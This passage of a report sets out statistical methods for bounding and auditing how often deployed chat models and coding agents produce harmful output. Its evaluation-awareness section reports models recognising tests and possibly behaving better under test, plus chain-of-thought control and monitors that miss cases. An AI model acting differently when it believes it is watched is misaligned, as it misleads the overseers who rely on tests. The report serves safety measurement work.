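An upper confidence bound on a simulated rate accounts only for sampling error. Running more simulations brings the bound closer to the simulated rate, but that rate may differ from the deployed rate. A developer can allow for this difference by multiplying the bound by a safety factor or, equivalently, dividing the limit by it. The last column of the table shows how many of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts would have been at least as high as the realised rate after being multiplied by the factor.

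| Safety factor | Highest simulated rate allowed | Clean simulated responses for a 0.1% limit | GPT-5.4 forecasts high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 of 20 |
| 2 | 0.05% | 5,990 | 15 of 20 |
| 5 | 0.02% | 14,978 | 19 of 20 |
| 21 | 0.0048% | 62,909 | 20 of 20 |

A company that can replay hundreds of thousands of conversations can easily collect the extra responses. The main drawback is that acceptable models would fail the check. Of the 11 disallowed-content categories, only sexual content exceeded 0.1% after GPT-5.4's release. Judging by the forecasts alone, a factor of 2 would have rejected only that category. A factor of 5 would also have rejected hate and harassment, whose realised rates were 0.039% and 0.063%. A factor of 21 would have passed only mental health and extremism.

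A factor of 5 looks reasonable for disallowed content. The worst underestimate in the nine such categories that the researchers list for all three releases was a factor of 4, for violent wrongdoing in GPT-5.2. But a factor chosen after seeing the errors is not guaranteed to hold for the next release. If the next error were drawn at random from the same population as these 20, it would have at most a 4.8% chance of exceeding the largest of them. The 20 errors come from one release and one pipeline, though, and a single software fault could inflate many of them at once.

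### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test because it recognises the test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Even a perfect statistical procedure would then be misleading. Suppose a model recognises 99% of test prompts as tests, mistakes 5.4% of real prompts for tests, and never responds harmfully to a prompt it takes to be a test. If harm is equally likely on all the prompts it takes to be real, its rate of harmful output in deployment is about 95 times its rate in testing.

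Those recognition rates are realistic. Williams and colleagues used a test from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025), in which a model classifies a record of an interaction as real use or an evaluation. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from six groups of conventional evaluations, often relying on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It also labeled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations and, OpenAI reports, 5.1% of replayed ones.

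The researchers also measured how often GPT-5.2 thought about being tested unprompted, as opposed to recognising a test when asked. They searched its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for statements that it was being evaluated for alignment. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of responses in two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real traffic. Replayed traffic was within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on this and every other measure they used. For ordinary chat, replaying real conversations seems to remove nearly all of the problem.

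Results for newer models and agents are less reassuring. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra in 2026, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases. The figure was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, constructed its own tests and found such reasoning in 41.1% of Astra's samples, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

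The effect of Astra recognising 9.6% of simulated tasks as tests depends on what it would have done if it hadn't recognised them. If those tasks were no more dangerous than the rest, and 0.76% of real tasks also look like tests to Astra, the deployed rate would be only about 10% higher than the simulated one. If Astra would have misbehaved in every task it recognised, the deployed rate could be higher by up to 9.6 percentage points, or 96 times the limit in the running example. OpenAI usefully checked its comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol by dropping every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer before those tasks were dropped. This check misses cases where a model recognises a test without writing it down, and OpenAI also reports that Astra controls what appears in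 its chain of thought better than earlier models did.

### Forecast rates in system cards

Developers have begun to publish forecasts of this kind, though not consistently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecasts how often GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed content in ChatGPT. For example, it forecasts harassment in 8.6 of every 100,000 responses. Its forecast for sexual content is 0.07%, up from a simulated 0.05% for GPT-5.5. A safety factor of 2 would raise that forecast to 0.14%, which would not meet a 0.1% limit.

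The card also reports that simulations of GPT-5.5 differed from GPT-5.5's real rates by a median factor of 1.2. This error is smaller than in the earlier results, but it includes only the error from the simulated environment, because both rates came from the same deployment's conversations. OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much after publishing them. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping the old software and graders running until it has compared the forecasts with the real rates.

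The September card for GPT-6 Astra has no counterpart in its section on disallowed content. It reports results on deliberately difficult prompts instead. Its simulation covers misaligned behaviour by coding agents inside OpenAI. In 54,218 replayed tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). (The result of no attempts to get around an automatic review, which Futurum's account attached to these tasks, came from a separate test, so it doesn't support the bound of 0.006% calculated earlier.)

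If the tasks were independent and the monitor made no mistakes, the 95% upper bound for Astra would be 0.083%. That is under 0.1%, but correcting for an underestimate by a factor of 1.2 would raise it to about 0.1%. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about internal use, not as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

### Auditing live responses

After release, a developer can replace the forecast with a measurement. In a random audit, software samples live responses uniformly at random, a judge labels them, and people review the ones it flags. Taking at most one response from each user keeps the samples close to independent. Because the responses come from real use, the audit needs no simulated environment or assumption about future prompts, and there is no test for the model to recognise.

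An audit of user complaints can't replace random sampling, because it would miss harmful responses that nobody reported. Automatic monitoring of every response can't replace it either, because the monitor, like any judge, misses some harm. OpenAI monitors most of GPT-6 Astra's outside use of tools for misaligned behaviour, but acknowledges that the monitor may miss cases and that harm can occur before it intervenes.

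The disadvantage of auditing after release is that the harm has already happened. At a rate of 0.1%, the service in the running example would produce 10,000 harmful responses a day during the audit. A staged release limits the damage. If the new model first answers 1% of traffic, it would produce 100 a day, and the audit would be just as informative about those users. Early users may differ from later ones, so the audit has to continue as the release widens.

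### Why daily bounds fail

Suppose the developer audits 3,000 responses a day and recomputes the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound every evening from all the data so far. Each evening's bound has at most a 5% chance of being below the true rate, but the chance that at least one bound is too low grows with repeated checks. If the limit is 0.1% and the true rate is exactly that, the chance that the bound has fallen below the limit on at least one evening is 5% after the first day and about 12% after a week. It reaches 100% if the audits continue indefinitely, so a developer who announces success the first time the bound falls below the limit will eventually do so for a model whose true rate equals the limit.

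A confidence sequence is a series of upper bounds, one for every possible look at the data. With 95% probability, none of them is ever below the true rate. This guarantee holds whether the tester looks daily or hourly, stops whenever the result is good enough, or carries on for years.

One simple version keeps a running score for every rate p that the model might have. Each score starts at 1. After each audited response, the tester multiplies it by

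- (1 − p/4) / (1 − p) if the response was harmless;
- 1/4 if it was harmful.

The score is a likelihood ratio, like Kaur's Λ turned upside down. It compares how well a rate of p/4 and a rate of p explain the data. If the true rate is p, the average multiplier is

p × 1/4 + (1 − p) × (1 − p/4)/(1 − p) = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality extends Markov's inequality to running scores of this kind: the chance that the score ever reaches 20, at any point, is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore rule out every rate whose score has reached 20. The upper bound is the highest rate that remains.

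With no harmful responses, the bound is about 4/n, compared with 3/n under the rule of three. Ruling out a harmful-response rate of 0.1% takes 3,992 clean responses, compared with 2,995 for a single planned test. If one response is harmful, it takes 5,841 responses in total, compared with 4,742 for a single planned test. The table follows an imaginary audit of 3,000 responses a day.

| Day | Responses audited | Harmful so far | Bound for a single look | Bound valid at every look |
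|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0 | 0.0998% | 0.133% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 0 | 0.0499% | 0.0665% |
| 3 | 9,000 | 1 | 0.0527% | 0.0649% |
| 7 | 21,000 | 3 | 0.0369% | 0.0454% |
| 30 | 90,000 | 12 | 0.0216% | 0.0291% |

With the confidence sequence, it takes until the second evening, instead of the first, to show that this model is under the limit. The extra day is a small drawback compared with the benefit of being able to check the results every day.

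The choice of p/4 affects how quickly the bound falls, but not whether it is valid. Using 0 instead would bring the number of responses needed, if none are harmful, back to 2,995, but a single harmful response would then permanently reduce the score to zero. With p/4, however, the bound never falls below about 1.85 times the observed rate, even over a long run. A tester who plans to monitor for months can average the scores from several choices, such as p/4, p/2 and 0.9p. The average also does not tend to grow when the true rate is p, so the same threshold of 20 applies, and the bound gets closer to the observed rate.

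### Detecting a change after release

The guarantee assumes the rate stays the same, and a long record of low rates can hide a recent increase. Suppose a model runs at 0.01% for 60 days and then someone publishes a jailbreak that raises the rate to 0.3%. The pooled bound would take about 11 days to climb back above 0.1%. By then, the service in the running example would have produced more than 300,000 harmful responses.

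The tester can use a second score as an alarm. It starts at 1 and compares a rate of 0.4% with the limit of 0.1%, so each harmful response multiplies it by 4 and each harmless one lowers it slightly. If the tester starts a fresh score every morning, the one started after the jailbreak will reach 20 after about 2,600 responses on average, or roughly a day of audits. Starting so many scores will produce occasional false alarms for a model close to the limit. Each false alarm requires an investigation, which is much better than issuing a false certificate.

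### When a certificate expires

A certificate covers one combination of model, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), sampling settings and user population. If any of these changes, the certificate is no longer valid, even if the new version is probably safer.

Changes like this are frequent. GPT-5.2's realised rate of disallowed sexual content was 0.089%, so it could have been correctly certified at 0.1%. Its replacement, GPT-5.4, exceeded that bound with a rate of 0.110%. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT in August 2026, the month after its release, and ran new safety evaluations for the update. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The prompts these agents receive are unlikely to resemble questions typed by people, so earlier measurements of chat traffic would not cover them.

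Rates also change while the model's name stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates and found that the rate for the typical category varied more within a deployment than between successive deployments. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during those weeks. But a certificate holder would face the same adjustments, so the result is a good reason to give certificates short expiry dates and to base forecasts on the most recent traffic.

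A certificate should therefore list the events that end it: new weights, a new system prompt, new tools, a new product or group of users, or a successful alarm. It should also have a fixed end date in case a change goes unnoticed. Once the certificate ends, the tester has to start a new confidence sequence with no data from the old one.

Every restart brings another chance of error, just as testing another candidate model does. With 12 restarts a year, the Bonferroni correction raises the number of clean responses required from 3,992 to 7,303. Auditing that many takes less than three days at 3,000 a day, which is feasible for most developers.

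### Privacy and outside auditors

Privacy restricts audits more than cost does. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from users who had allowed it, removed identifying information automatically, and reported only totals. An audit under the same rules provides no evidence about users who opted out, and any certificate based on it should include that limitation.

OpenAI points out that laboratories usually can't share private conversations with academics or safety organisations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their simulations with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent traffic. They were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders can use such forecasts to spot a large problem,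 but the conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and came from ChatGPT users, so they may be less informative about other companies' models or about agents.

Outside auditors also can't usually read a model's chain of thought, and some categories depend on it, such as statements that are false according to the model's reasoning. Without the chain of thought, the average error in the misalignment categories was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, though this difference could be due to chance.

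A regulator could instead have the auditor choose the sampling rule and the judge, and have the developer run both on its own servers and hand over only the counts. That protects users and stops the developer from choosing what to measure. However, people still have to review the conversations the judge flags, which are likely to be among the most sensitive on the service. At 3,000 responses a day, a judge with a 0.5% false-positive rate would send reviewers about 15 harmless private conversations daily.
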